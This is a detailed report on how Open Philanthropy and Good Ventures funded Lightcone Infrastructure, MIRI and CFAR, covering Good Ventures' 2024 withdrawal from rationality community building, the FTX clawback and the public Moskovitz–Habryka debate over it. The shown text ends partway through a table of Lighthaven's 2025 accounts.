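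Open Philanthropy's later grant for SPARC, recommended in August 2022, covered two years, but CFAR could not simply use it for adult workshops. CFAR therefore still had ties to Open Philanthropy shortly before the 2024 withdrawal, but it had received no general support for several years.

### Lightcone's growing share

Lightcone's dependence is the hardest to measure. Open Philanthropy provided 19% of the income on the joint returns in 2022 and 41% in 2023, but both figures need some correction.

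The 2022 figure for Open Philanthropy's share of Lightcone's income is probably too low, because the total includes money that Lightcone could not keep. Lightcone had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November, and it later had to give about half of that money back.

The 2023 share may be too high because the two sets of grants overlapped. The first began in September 2022 and the second in October 2023, and each ran for two years. If the money is counted month by month, the grants supplied about $2.6 million in 2023 instead of $3.7 million, which lowers the share to 29%. Counting this way also moves more of the money into 2024, when Lightcone had less income from other sources.

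Oliver Habryka wrote in Lightcone Infrastructure's late 2024 fundraising appeal that during 2023 it went from being an $8-million-a-year organization to a $3-million-a-year one. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants were worth $2.25 million a year, or 28% of the larger figure. Its 2023 grants were worth $1.48 million a year, or 49% of the smaller figure, so Lightcone depended more on Open Philanthropy even though it was receiving less.

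Open Philanthropy's published grants to LessWrong and Lightcone add up to $8.22 million. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, Pollock used the chart of donors in Lightcone's appeal to estimate that Open Philanthropy had given over $8 million.

### Open Philanthropy's limit of one-half

In a March 2017 blog post, Open Philanthropy wrote that it usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, because an organization too dependent on one funder would be "fragile". MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) cites this post to explain the size of the three-year grant.

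MIRI had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate that it could usefully spend $2.5 million a year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay half, on the condition that MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere. It would consider giving more if MIRI found good uses for the money and attracted enough outside support to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below 50%.

This arrangement gave MIRI a reason to keep looking for other donors, but losing those donors could also put some of its Open Philanthropy funding at risk. MIRI outgrew its estimate almost at once, spending $3.7 million in 2018 and $6.1 million in 2019. By 2020, Open Philanthropy's share was well above half by any of the measures above.

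The limit was only a preference. Karnofsky later said that Open Philanthropy was just nervous about providing more than 50% of an organization's money and sometimes provided 95%. He explained that an organization with one funder answers to nobody else, and that its staff may be afraid to annoy that funder because they have not built up any other support.

Karnofsky also described a different way that Open Philanthropy sometimes chose its share. It estimated how much money all of an organization's likely donors had in total, then paid in proportion to its own part of that total, which was often about two-thirds. MIRI's share in 2020 was close to this, though the published explanation for that grant mentions only the committee's votes.

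Having each funder give in proportion to its resources does little to protect the recipient from losing a large funder, though it may be a fair way to share costs. If one funder has two-thirds of the money available for a kind of work, the remaining donors would have to triple their giving to replace it. Limiting a funder's share to 50% also does little if the other donors can't give more.

### What FTX cost Lightcone

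For a short time, the FTX Future Fund was a second very large funder. It funded Lightcone's work and encouraged it to expand aggressively, but never paid directly for Lighthaven. Lightcone bought the property for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Habryka originally projected that the campus would need about $1 million a year in donations.

After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone to recover the grants for the company's creditors. Lightcone returned around half of the money and spent another 15% on legal fees. That left about 35% for its work, and much of that had presumably been spent already. Habryka wrote that the legal defense took up most of his energy for a year.

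The threat of such a claim made it awkward to ask anyone else for help. In its 2023 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said that funding had been "quite tight" since the collapse and that it wanted $3 million to $6 million for the next 12 months. One reader warned Habryka that discussing the FTX money in public might encourage people to sue. He replied that he had thought about this for a few hours and consulted CFAR, Lightcone's legal sponsor, before deciding to be open about it. Another reader thanked Lightcone for telling donors about the risk, but donors who read the exchange had to consider that a new gift might replace money owed to the estate.

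The campus also made it harder for Lightcone to cut spending, because the mortgage interest was due whether or not any grants arrived. Lighthaven took in about $1.8 million in 2024 and cost $2.6 million to run, including that interest, so it could not yet help pay for LessWrong.

LessWrong could not support itself with advertising either. It had about 20 million page views a year, and Habryka estimated that ads would bring in $2 per thousand views, or $40,000 a year. His more generous estimate, based on a comparison with YouTube, was at most about $90,000. The website cost more than $1 million a year.

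### The remaining institutional funders

With FTX gone and Good Ventures leaving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, was the only one of Lightcone's three largest funders left. It continued to support Lightcone but faced two obstacles to giving more.

SFF asks a changing group of evaluators to recommend grants, but doesn't let them recommend money for applicants they have close ties to. Habryka wrote that about half of the evaluators had historically been unable to recommend money for Lightcone, mostly because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone had spent years bringing together people who worked on AI risk, so the evaluators SFF chose for their knowledge of that field were often too close to Lightcone to judge it.

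The other obstacle came from the FTX settlement. Tallinn and an affiliated organization provided $1.7 million toward it, as a kind of advance on future donations. In return, Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF's evaluators recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half reached $1.29 million. He thought this lower sum was fairer than recovering the full $1.7 million, so about $410,000 of the money was in effect a gift.

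At that rate, the evaluators would have to recommend $2.58 million before Lightcone began receiving full grants again. If they recommended $1 million a year, this would take more than two and a half years. The recusals could reduce Lightcone's funding further. If a full group of evaluators would have recommended $1 million, but the absence of half of them cut this to $500,000, Tallinn would pay $250,000. This is only a rough illustration, because the actual effect depends on who is left in the group.

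Lightcone had also ruled out two smaller sources of funding itself. Habryka had spent 10% to 20% of his time over five years helping to manage the LTFF. Because of that conflict of interest, Lightcone never applied to the LTFF or to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which belongs to the same organization. Habryka was confident that both would have looked favorably on Lightcone if he had never been involved. This can't be checked because neither fund considered an application, but the LTFF did support a similar organization, giving MIRI $100,000 in 2020.

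Lightcone had a similar problem with Lightspeed Grants, a program it set up to help donors find and fund projects. Habryka did not feel comfortable having Lightcone apply for money from a program it ran. Its work helping donors give money away thus reduced the number of donors who could give to Lightcone.

### How much of Lightcone's 2022 funding remained

Habryka estimated that all this left Lightcone with one-sixth of its 2022 funding. He treated its three largest funders as if each had supplied a third. FTX and Open Philanthropy were gone, which left the third from SFF. Half of that would go toward the settlement advance, so Lightcone could expect only the other half:

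1 − ⅓ − ⅓ − (½ × ⅓) = ⅙

By this calculation, FTX did more damage to Lightcone than Good Ventures did. FTX accounts for the loss of half of the original funding (its own third and the sixth that Tallinn was withholding), compared with a third for Good Ventures. FTX's money had also disappeared well before June 2024, so Lightcone was already much smaller and poorer when Good Ventures withdrew.

Habryka called the estimate extremely rough, and in some ways it is too pessimistic. It counts a temporary reduction in SFF's grants as permanent, and it leaves out Lighthaven's income from clients and donations from individuals. In 2023, Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave Lightcone $1 million. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. The $2 million from Buterin and McCaleb alone was nearly as much as one year of Open Philanthropy's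 2022 grants.

Replacing Open Philanthropy's grants with gifts from Buterin or McCaleb was risky, because the grants promised two years of support and neither donor had promised to give again. 2022 may also be a misleading baseline, because Lightcone's income that year was unusually high and included FTX money it could not keep. The fall in income would look smaller measured from a more typical year, but Lightcone had taken on a campus and a mortgage during the boom and could not return to its old costs.

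### Did Open Philanthropy discourage other funders?

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared Good Ventures' decision on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2024. In that post, Open Philanthropy called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. Berger thought that more donors would make these fields more stable by bringing in money from other sources and by reducing the demands on Good Ventures' time and energy that came with being by far the largest funder.

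He also said Open Philanthropy had not done more about this sooner because it had concentrated on finding enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets. It planned to help other donors after meeting those targets, but the withdrawal made it bring those plans forward.

Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy was largely responsible for the shortage of funders. He had worked for years on projects to bring in more funders, most notably SFF, whose software Lightcone helped build, and Lightspeed Grants. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund these projects and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them.

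Another commenter was surprised by this complaint, because Tallinn already wanted to give away large sums and it seemed natural for him to pay for the programs that helped him do it. That would also keep him independent of Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy paid instead, it would only be distributing its own money by a different route, and could later withdraw it. The commenter thought an endowment that Open Philanthropy could not withdraw might be an exception.

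Habryka answered that he had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for software development and staff, so that donors other than Tallinn could use Lightspeed Grants. He had never wanted its money to give away. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave these costs to Tallinn. He thought the discouragement had done more harm than the refusals. He had picked up most of it in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff over several years.

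The refusals are easier to confirm than the discouragement. Habryka said he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants largely because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. This broadly matches the exit grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in October 2023 for Lightcone's other work. Habryka's account is the only source for the conversations, and he gave it just after losing a major funder. Lightcone put it more mildly in its appeal a few months later, saying that funders other than SFF had been less enthusiastic about this work than about its other projects.

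SFF grew despite whatever Open Philanthropy's staff said. By Habryka's count, the software that Lightcone helped build had been used to distribute more than $100 million in five years. Open Philanthropy had also required MIRI to raise half its budget elsewhere in 2017, which suggests it did not generally want to remain the only funder. It may have wanted its grantees to find more donors but thought that building new grantmaking programs was a poor use of Lightcone's time.

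Moskovitz agreed with Habryka on the main point. He wrote that they both wanted more funders for these causes, and that Good Ventures' position as sole funder was getting in the way. He said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have" dissuaded Habryka, without confirming or denying that it had, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

When FTX appeared, Moskovitz felt that the field was finally getting several large funders, and he became fixated on the lack of them again only after FTX collapsed. A commenter told him that two big funders had never been enough. Moskovitz agreed, but said he had seen FTX as a sign that others would follow. He wrote that "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true to him.

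## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 and the reasons given

Lightcone lost its Open Philanthropy support in two steps, the first eight months before Good Ventures' announcement. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy granted $2,590,000 for LessWrong and new projects, and only the $370,000 exit grant for Lightcone's other work.

In the comments under Good Ventures' June 2024 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, Habryka recalled that Open Philanthropy took six months over his request and then told him "out of the blue" that it would fund only LessWrong. He said it never asked what the other projects would cost, and he guessed that nobody had seriously considered them. The grant was slightly broader than he remembered, since it also paid for exploring new projects.

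Open Philanthropy had at least sorted through Lightcone's projects and kept the one it valued most. Good Ventures' decision in 2024 removed that option.

### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" within its larger focus areas. These made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole program, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees who were immediately affected, and it apologized to them. It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. It thought it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

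The foundation attributed the cuts to its rapid growth. It had added many new areas within a couple of years without allowing for the time its leaders needed to understand each one. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt "more bought in" on.

These percentages measure shares of the foundation's giving, not recipients' losses. Five percent of what Good Ventures paid out on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023 is just under $29 million. Lightcone received about a quarter of 1% of the foundation's giving, an amount equal to about half of Lightcone's reduced budget.

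Good Ventures expected its giving to keep growing, so the withdrawal was not a way to save money either. According to a reply under the post, the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, and money from the dropped strategies would go to other strategies in that area.

Berger also wrote in the announcement that, outside the excluded sub-causes, Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore had to consider how much trouble a grant might cause the foundation, as well as how much good it might do.

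### The known exclusions

Good Ventures never published a list of the areas it was leaving. Several people asked for one in the comments, including a small donor who wanted to know which areas would now be short of money. Moskovitz refused to discuss specific decisions because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". He later said he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate the exact limits of what Good Ventures would fund.

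The public information comes from several people. Berger named research on whether digital minds, such as conscious AI systems, could deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to enter this area, so Good Ventures was declining to fund new work rather than ending existing support. Another commenter listed wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare and gene editing. The commenter gave no source, but Moskovitz discussed insect welfare in the same thread as something he wanted others to fund. Rethink Priorities, a research group, also lost Good Ventures' support for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals.

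Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI, was by then working on AI policy at Open Philanthropy. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the forum, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Habryka is the main source for the exclusion of rationality community building, though Moskovitz's comments support his account.

| Kind of work | Who made the exclusion public | Change announced in October 2025 |
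|---|---|---|
| Moral status of digital minds | Berger | Open to recommendations |
| Wild animal and invertebrate welfare | A forum commenter; Moskovitz on insects | None |
| Gene editing, probably of animals | The same commenter | None |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Muehlhauser | Wider range considered, case by case |
| Rationality community building | Habryka | None |

A commenter replying to Muehlhauser thought Good Ventures had every right to decline work that conflicted with its values, but that such a dominant funder should be open about it. Someone who knew that Good Ventures would not fund a neglected field might decide to earn money and donate to that field instead of looking for a job in it. Without a list of what was excluded, people choosing careers couldn't make that decision sensibly.

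### How a small amount of community building could rule out a whole project

In Lightcone's late 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that doing "almost any amount" of rationality community building made a project ineligible for Good Ventures' money. He said the rule applied even if such work was a small part of what an organization did, and even if there was a strong case for funding the organization on other grounds.

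Suppose a group spends 95% of its budget on AI safety research and 5% on rationalist meetups. A funder that wanted to stop paying for the meetups could restrict its grant to research. Under the rule Habryka described, the group would get nothing unless it gave up the meetups. Lightcone could not qualify by making a similar change, because its largest online project was LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, and closing it to get a grant would have defeated the purpose of the grant.

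LessWrong was the part of Lightcone that Open Philanthropy wanted to keep funding in 2023, but under the 2024 rule, only months later, it helped make the whole organization ineligible.

In the forum discussion, Habryka called the policy "more of a blacklist than a simple redirecting of resources", noting that Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still considered a priority. He knew the rule only from an email and from what others had told him, and he later admitted that its exact limits seemed confusing and unsettled. He also had an interest in presenting it as unreasonable. But Moskovitz did not deny that the exclusion was broad. He first took the blacklist remark as an accusation of lying, then explained that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to reduce the areas causing problems. Habryka thought the announcement should have made this clearer but did not consider it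 a lie.

### What has reopened since

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported in the same thread that Good Ventures was again open to some of the work it had declined. Good Ventures would support recommendations on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy (the study of large questions about humanity's future). For now it would judge these case by case. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change, because it was already directing more money from other donors.

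It did not mention rationality community building. No known public statement since then has made the area eligible for funding again, so the exclusion appears to stand as of late 2026.

Good Ventures has become much less cautious about expanding in general. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger described the foundation as eager to speed up its giving and hoped his own organization would stay willing to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. Coefficient Giving has since reported a one-off surge in Good Ventures' giving and invited proposals for new funds in global health and wellbeing, each with a general manager responsible for it. This is not a return to rationality work, but it fits Moskovitz's claim that money was never the foundation's constraint.

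Moskovitz himself has resumed some dealings with Lightcone. In 2026 Habryka launched a platform where donors can find projects and fund them together. He named Moskovitz in *Lightcone Commons* as one of the big funders in the platform's first round, though the list was tentative and any funder could withdraw.

Each donor on the platform decides where their money goes, so Moskovitz could take part without funding any rationalist projects. Lightcone would still earn its 3% platform fee, which is discounted for large amounts. On $5 million in grants, the full fee would be $150,000. That would be payment for a service and would not show that Good Ventures had lifted its exclusion.

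### Limited energy and low conviction

Moskovitz defended the withdrawal at length in the forum comments and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. His comments now appear under the name "anonymous", as do some by other people, but readers can often identify his from the replies.

Some readers doubted that limited time was the real reason. One asked why research on digital minds should take up more of the foundation's attention than technical AI safety. Moskovitz answered that the demands of funding included "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he called "more finite than capital".

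He gave two examples. Good Ventures' national political work caused him "anxiety about potential retribution", but he believed in that work. He was less convinced that insects deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs: "I think I could be convinced, but I haven't been yet". He would rather see "someone who actually feels strongly about that take the wheel". The sums were small, but he noticed that such minor areas were accumulating.

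He described the areas Good Ventures left as combining "low conviction + highest pain potential". Potential pain alone was not enough to end funding, since the political work also carried it and continued. He could still call the abandoned areas "valuable (in expectation anyway)" because a grant may do more good than harm on average and still demand more attention than a funder wants to give. For digital minds, he hoped to find a funder who would also take on the intellectual and public debate that came with the research.

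This explanation is harder to apply to LessWrong, because Open Philanthropy had funded it for four years and had staff who understood it well. Habryka therefore asked Moskovitz either to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone helped reduce AI risk or to evaluate Lightcone himself if he had time.

Moskovitz replied that "if I have the time is precisely the problem". He could not know everyone in the community, and he had "disagreed with the specific outcomes on too many occasions to trust by default". Good Ventures had first tried choosing grants more carefully, but he wrote that he could not "tie initial impressions at grant time to those outcomes" well enough for that to work.

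The best argument for a broad rule is that studying an organization's plans, staff and accounts before a grant won't reveal who will become prominent on its forum, or whom a client will invite to speak at its venue a year later. If a funder objects to those outcomes, a more thorough investigation may not help.

Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also wrote that he did not "sufficiently trust OPs judgement either", even though Berger had described Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as "deeply aligned" in the post above his remark. The two organizations could agree on most of their work and still disagree about the rationalists. But the remark shows that a shortage of time was not the whole problem, because Moskovitz could have left the decision to Open Philanthropy's staff if he had fully trusted their judgment.

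### Responsibility, decoupling and unwelcome speakers

Moskovitz felt responsible for what grantees did with his support, writing that "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise". He would rather "leave potential value on the table" than continue as before. He no longer wanted to "be responsible for" the rationalist community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

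That standard differs from Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving, which tolerates many failures for the sake of a few successes. Moskovitz was saying that some of LessWrong's results were unacceptable to him even if the overall effect was good, not that LessWrong had failed by the hits-based standard.

His main complaint was about decoupling, a rationalist habit of judging an idea separately from its associations. A person who decouples might listen to a writer's argument about prediction markets without considering the writer's views on race. Defenders think this lets people learn from anyone who has something true to say. Critics answer that an invitation or a friendly audience also gives the writer standing, whatever the talk is about.

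Habryka had argued that people working on difficult problems must be free to follow arguments to unpopular conclusions. Moskovitz agreed with this "spiritually", but "not with the way it is practiced". He said it had become "a kind of purity test" that brought "the most fringe of opinion holders into the fold" as long as they held "at least one true+contrarian view". He wanted to concentrate on the true and contrarian views he considered most important, and said rationalists who wanted complete freedom in spending their grants should find funders who shared their belief in decoupling.

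Habryka thought this misrepresented the community. He wrote that rationalists don't dismiss everything a person says because of one shunned opinion, but they are very selective about whom they come to respect. He also said he had never asked for unlimited freedom, and that he wanted Good Ventures to judge him by his effect on AI risk. He later added that he too found many people on LessWrong despicable. As the person running a platform for debate, he saw his job as helping others form their own beliefs, not imposing his.

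Another commenter thought LessWrong was about as edgy as the Effective Altruism Forum, and that neither was very edgy. They suspected Moskovitz had in mind a controversial speaker at Manifest, a 2024 conference held at Lighthaven. Manifest had drawn criticism because some participants held views that many consider racist. The commenter thought it unfair to blame the rationalists, since Manifest was no more their event than the effective altruists'.

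Moskovitz disagreed, writing that "rationalists are the force that actively makes room for it", even in spaces that belong to others. He cited a forum post from the week before as "a frankly stark example" but did not say which one. He wrote that he could not choose the norms of the wider effective altruism community, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

Later in the discussion he gave a more personal reason: "I don't want to wake up anymore to somebody I personally loathe getting platformed". He especially disliked finding out afterwards that he had "paid for the platform". He did not name the person or the event, so Manifest is only a plausible guess.

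Any financial connection between Good Ventures and Manifest was indirect. One of Manifest's organizers wrote that the conference had never received Open Philanthropy money. Good Ventures had supported Lightcone, which ran the venue, but its last grants were mostly for LessWrong. Those grants could still have let Lightcone spend more of its other donations on the venue. Whether that amounts to paying for the platform depends on how far a donor's responsibility extends, and Moskovitz took a broad view.

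Manifest 2024 can explain at most part of the withdrawal. Open Philanthropy had already recommended the exit grant for most of Lightcone's other work in October 2023, and Moskovitz described a series of disagreements rather than a single incident.

### How much did reputation matter?

Many of Good Ventures' critics thought its main motive was public relations. Habryka suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not consider the abandoned areas valuable, and that they had strong opinions about work that might hurt their reputation or was "weird" in ways that could cause them problems.

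Moskovitz rejected the first guess but called the second "basically right". He added that the funding harmed "the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". For example, he said research on digital minds might make people think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. Readers took this as admitting that he was worried about public relations.

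He later withdrew his agreement with Habryka's comment, complaining that readers had universally misunderstood what he thought he was affirming. He said he had agreed because the comment seemed to go beyond reputation, and that the digital minds example was not about reputation. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". Habryka replied that he had not meant only public relations either.

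The retraction is only partly convincing, because reputation clearly mattered to Moskovitz. An example about giving the public a false idea of AI safety concerns how the field looks to outsiders, even if his own name is not at stake. He also wrote that the existence of another large foundation, FTX's, "didn't insulate me from reputation risks".

Concern about bad press does not explain very well what Moskovitz kept funding. One commenter observed that most of the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year had concerned FTX and the risk of an AI catastrophe. Yet Good Ventures continued to fund AI safety and stopped funding shrimp welfare, which had drawn few controversial headlines. Moskovitz conceded that the bad press would continue, but said he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR". Funding fewer controversial areas could still help, even if the most controversial one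 stayed. But that policy only makes sense if he valued AI safety enough to accept the trouble it caused him, so his convictions are also part of the explanation.

Other readers thought the critics had missed a simpler, moral motive. One suggested that Moskovitz believed people should do things well and take responsibility for the consequences, and that he no longer wanted to pay for work he did not endorse. Moskovitz said that endorsement explained part of his decision but not all of it. Another reader later argued that Moskovitz was probably refusing to support racism because he thought it was wrong, and that Habryka had turned a disagreement about racism into one about courage. That reader admitted knowing little of the background, and Moskovitz never put it in those terms. Still, his remark about people he loathed sounds more like moral disgust than concern about the press.

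This argument rested on a factual disagreement about whether unusual ideas attract donors or drive them away. Habryka believed that work on questions such as wild animal suffering and digital minds had attracted Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and he expected such people to give less support if the field became more conventional. Moskovitz had seen the movement becoming "less and less appealing to other funders", which he believed was connected to the problems that led him to withdraw. He thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition.

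The known examples favor Habryka because he could name his donors, while Moskovitz was talking about people who had stayed away. Nobody can count those people, so the examples don't settle the question. Both could be right if unusual ideas attract a few very committed donors and repel a larger number of cautious ones.

### The endowment proposal and Chesa Boudin

One commenter suggested a way for Good Ventures to support unusual work without answering for it. The foundation could make a single large gift to a legally independent organization, which would then choose its own grants. Good Ventures could truthfully tell critics that it had no power to stop those grants.

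Moskovitz answered, "I proposed this myself at one point". He said his team had told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept this defense. People would still hold Good Ventures responsible for whatever the new organization funded.

He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group for work unrelated to Boudin. The group later supported him, and many people in the city came to see Good Ventures as one of his backers. Moskovitz wrote that he "did not even vote for him". The foundation published a clarification, but it helped only a little.

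Critics linked Good Ventures to Boudin even though it had not chosen to support him, had not paid for the support and could not have foreseen it from the grant's purpose. An endowment would put one more organization between the foundation and the final recipient, but it would also be larger and more conspicuous than an ordinary grant. If a single grant for unrelated work could create this association, an endowment set up to fund controversial projects would probably create a stronger one.

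Boudin's case is weaker as an argument against Habryka's view of how donors should behave. Habryka thought Moskovitz could fund good projects without defending each one, much as billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves. The case shows that critics may blame a donor unfairly, but not that the donor must respond or that the blame did more harm than the grant did good. Still, Moskovitz found the blame a burden, and other people can't easily tell him that it wasn't.

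Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect the foundation's reputation, and he thought that adding layers between a donor and a project to hide their connection damaged trust. He supported an endowment because it would create a funder that Good Ventures could not control. He had advocated one many times, but now thought it was too late.

An endowment would also be expensive. At a 5% annual payout, it would need about $30 million to replace Lightcone's $1.48 million a year. A fund that spent everything within a few years would need much less, but its grantees would then have to find another funder. Moskovitz remained sympathetic and wrote that "maybe we'll come back to it in some years" if the field could not attract other large donors.

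Berger said that Open Philanthropy was open to finding other donors for the excluded work. Habryka doubted that this would work, because Open Philanthropy's staff would still worry about how grants made with someone else's money might reflect on Moskovitz. He thought a new donor with more than about $200 million should set up a separate organization, perhaps with some of Open Philanthropy's staff.

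Moskovitz hoped Open Philanthropy would be "not synonymous" with Good Ventures. He said his apparent power came from the lack of other funders for unusual work, not from his formal position, and offered to give up his board seat. Leaving the board might have reassured a new donor, but Good Ventures would still have supplied most of the money.

### The dispute over right-of-center work

The argument about reputation soon spread to politics. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", and he blamed Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation in a polarized country. The leader of another organization replied only, "This is false." Habryka was frustrated that someone in authority had contradicted him without evidence.

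Others offered possible examples. One person pointed to Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported for its work with conservative lawmakers on foreign aid. Habryka replied that he was talking about American politics, and that being right of center means something quite different in Norway. Another person named three grants to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration, and a 2021 grant to a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC.

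The American Conservative Union is clearly right of center, so Open Philanthropy had not always avoided such groups. Niskanen is a weaker example, since even the person who cited it considered it centrist with a libertarian bent. The 2021 grant also can't show what Good Ventures would accept after 2024.

To check more recent grants, Habryka gave an AI model a spreadsheet of those from 2024 and concluded from its answer that there were no public counterexamples. When another commenter suggested also asking about left-leaning grants, the model seemed to count animal advocacy and global health as left-wing, which made it a poor judge of what makes a grant political. Habryka admitted that the test was imperfect.

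In the most informative reply, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures had declined to fund some right-of-center advocacy, but said the boundaries were fuzzy and far from the total ban Habryka had described. The foundation still funded groups that worked with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowship program, and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center projects to other donors. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work on AI, but that promising projects were scarce and his team had spent years looking for them.

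Habryka was not persuaded, noting that by Muehlhauser's account, outside donors turned down most of the grants Open Philanthropy suggested to them, while Good Ventures had historically accepted almost everything. An organization that had to rely on outside donors was therefore much less likely to be funded, and its founders might reasonably avoid working with the political right. He also thought the search had found few good projects partly because Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had cut it off from the people who could run them.

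Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much of the giving influenced by Open Philanthropy still came from Good Ventures. Habryka estimated about 95% and offered to bet that the figure for 2024 was above 90%. Muehlhauser said 95% was too high, especially for his own team. Open Philanthropy later reported that other funders provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed that year, which would leave about 85% from Good Ventures.

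Habryka might still have won his bet, because he wanted to exclude money that the other donors would have given anyway. Suppose Open Philanthropy directed $100, of which $15 came from other donors, and half of that $15 would have gone to the same projects without its help. Only $7.50 of the outside money would then count, so Good Ventures' share would be 85 ÷ 92.5, or about 92%, and Habryka would win. He would lose if more than about 63% of the outside money depended on Open Philanthropy.

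Habryka's claim of a near-total ban was too strong, but the flat denial was also misleading. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider "a wider range" of right-of-center AI policy work, which confirmed that the range had been narrower before.

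## What the loss of funding did to Lightcone, MIRI and CFAR

Good Ventures' 2024 decision hurt Lightcone far more than MIRI or CFAR, but Lightcone had made its deepest cuts a year earlier. MIRI was funding itself from savings and hired new staff in 2024. CFAR had run almost no workshops since 2020.

### Lightcone's cuts in 2023

Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million during 2023, and much of the drop came from the end of its Lighthaven renovation. According to Habryka, Lightcone spent $10.5 million in the year before its June 2023 appeal. The renovation accounted for $6.25 million and raised the property's value by about half that amount. The other $4.25 million covered everything else.

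For the following year, Habryka planned to spend $4 million and earn $1 million from renting out the campus, which gives the $3 million figure. The $4 million included $700,000 to finish the renovation and $1 million in mortgage interest, leaving $2.3 million for everything else, a little over half of the earlier $4.25 million.

Most of that reduction came from closing the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley, in early 2023. The offices and a smaller related project had together cost $2.25 million a year. In its appeal that June, Lightcone listed its remaining projects, including LessWrong, the new campus, grantmaking software and investigations of harm caused by institutions in the community.

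Lightcone also began charging for the campus. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* quotes roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects that Lightcone considered good for the world. At those rates, a three-day conference for 200 people would bring in $60,000 to $150,000.

All of this happened before June 2024, so Good Ventures' announcement can't have caused it. FTX's collapse is a much better explanation, since FTX money had supported the high spending.

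### What the 2024 decision cost Lightcone

Open Philanthropy's last grant to Lightcone for LessWrong and new projects was worth about $1.3 million a year. Good Ventures' decision cost Lightcone that much each year if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have renewed the grant at the same rate. The loss could be smaller, because Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to renew.

Lightcone Infrastructure might have run short of money in the winter of 2024–25 even if Good Ventures had stayed. The grant covered two years from October 2023, but by late November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and said it was no longer getting any Open Philanthropy money. Apparently it had already received and spent the whole grant. A friendly funder could, however, have renewed the grant early.

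Habryka told a commenter that Lightcone had cut staff salaries in half, on average, for the previous six to eight months, so the cuts began sometime between spring and early summer 2024. He had given up his own salary entirely. He had also donated about $300,000 to keep Lightcone running, apparently at the end of 2023. He did not think this could last and expected to lose staff eventually.

### The appeal of 2024–25

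Habryka asked donors for $3 million. Lightcone's normal budget was $4.45 million a year, including $1.4 million for six core staff, and it expected about $2.55 million from Lighthaven's clients, so $1.9 million of the request was to cover the gap. The other $1 million or so was for mortgage interest that had been due in November 2024. Lightcone had negotiated a delay until March 2025, so it had to make two annual payments within twelve months.

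He told donors that the first million would keep Lightcone running until May, the second until the next interest payment in November, and the third until the end of 2025.

By 19 January 2025, donors had given just over $2.1 million, and Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000. This was short of the goal but above $2 million, below which he thought Lightcone would probably have closed or made very extensive cuts. His backup plan was to borrow against a building worth about $1 million that Lightcone owned next to the campus, but he didn't need to, because grants from SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund arrived in mid-2025 and covered the delayed interest.

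### Lighthaven's income and the 2025 accounts

Lighthaven earned much more in 2025 than Habryka had forecast, but it also cost much more to run.

| | 2024 | 2025, forecast | 2025, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep and staff | $1.6m | $1.6m | $2.6m |
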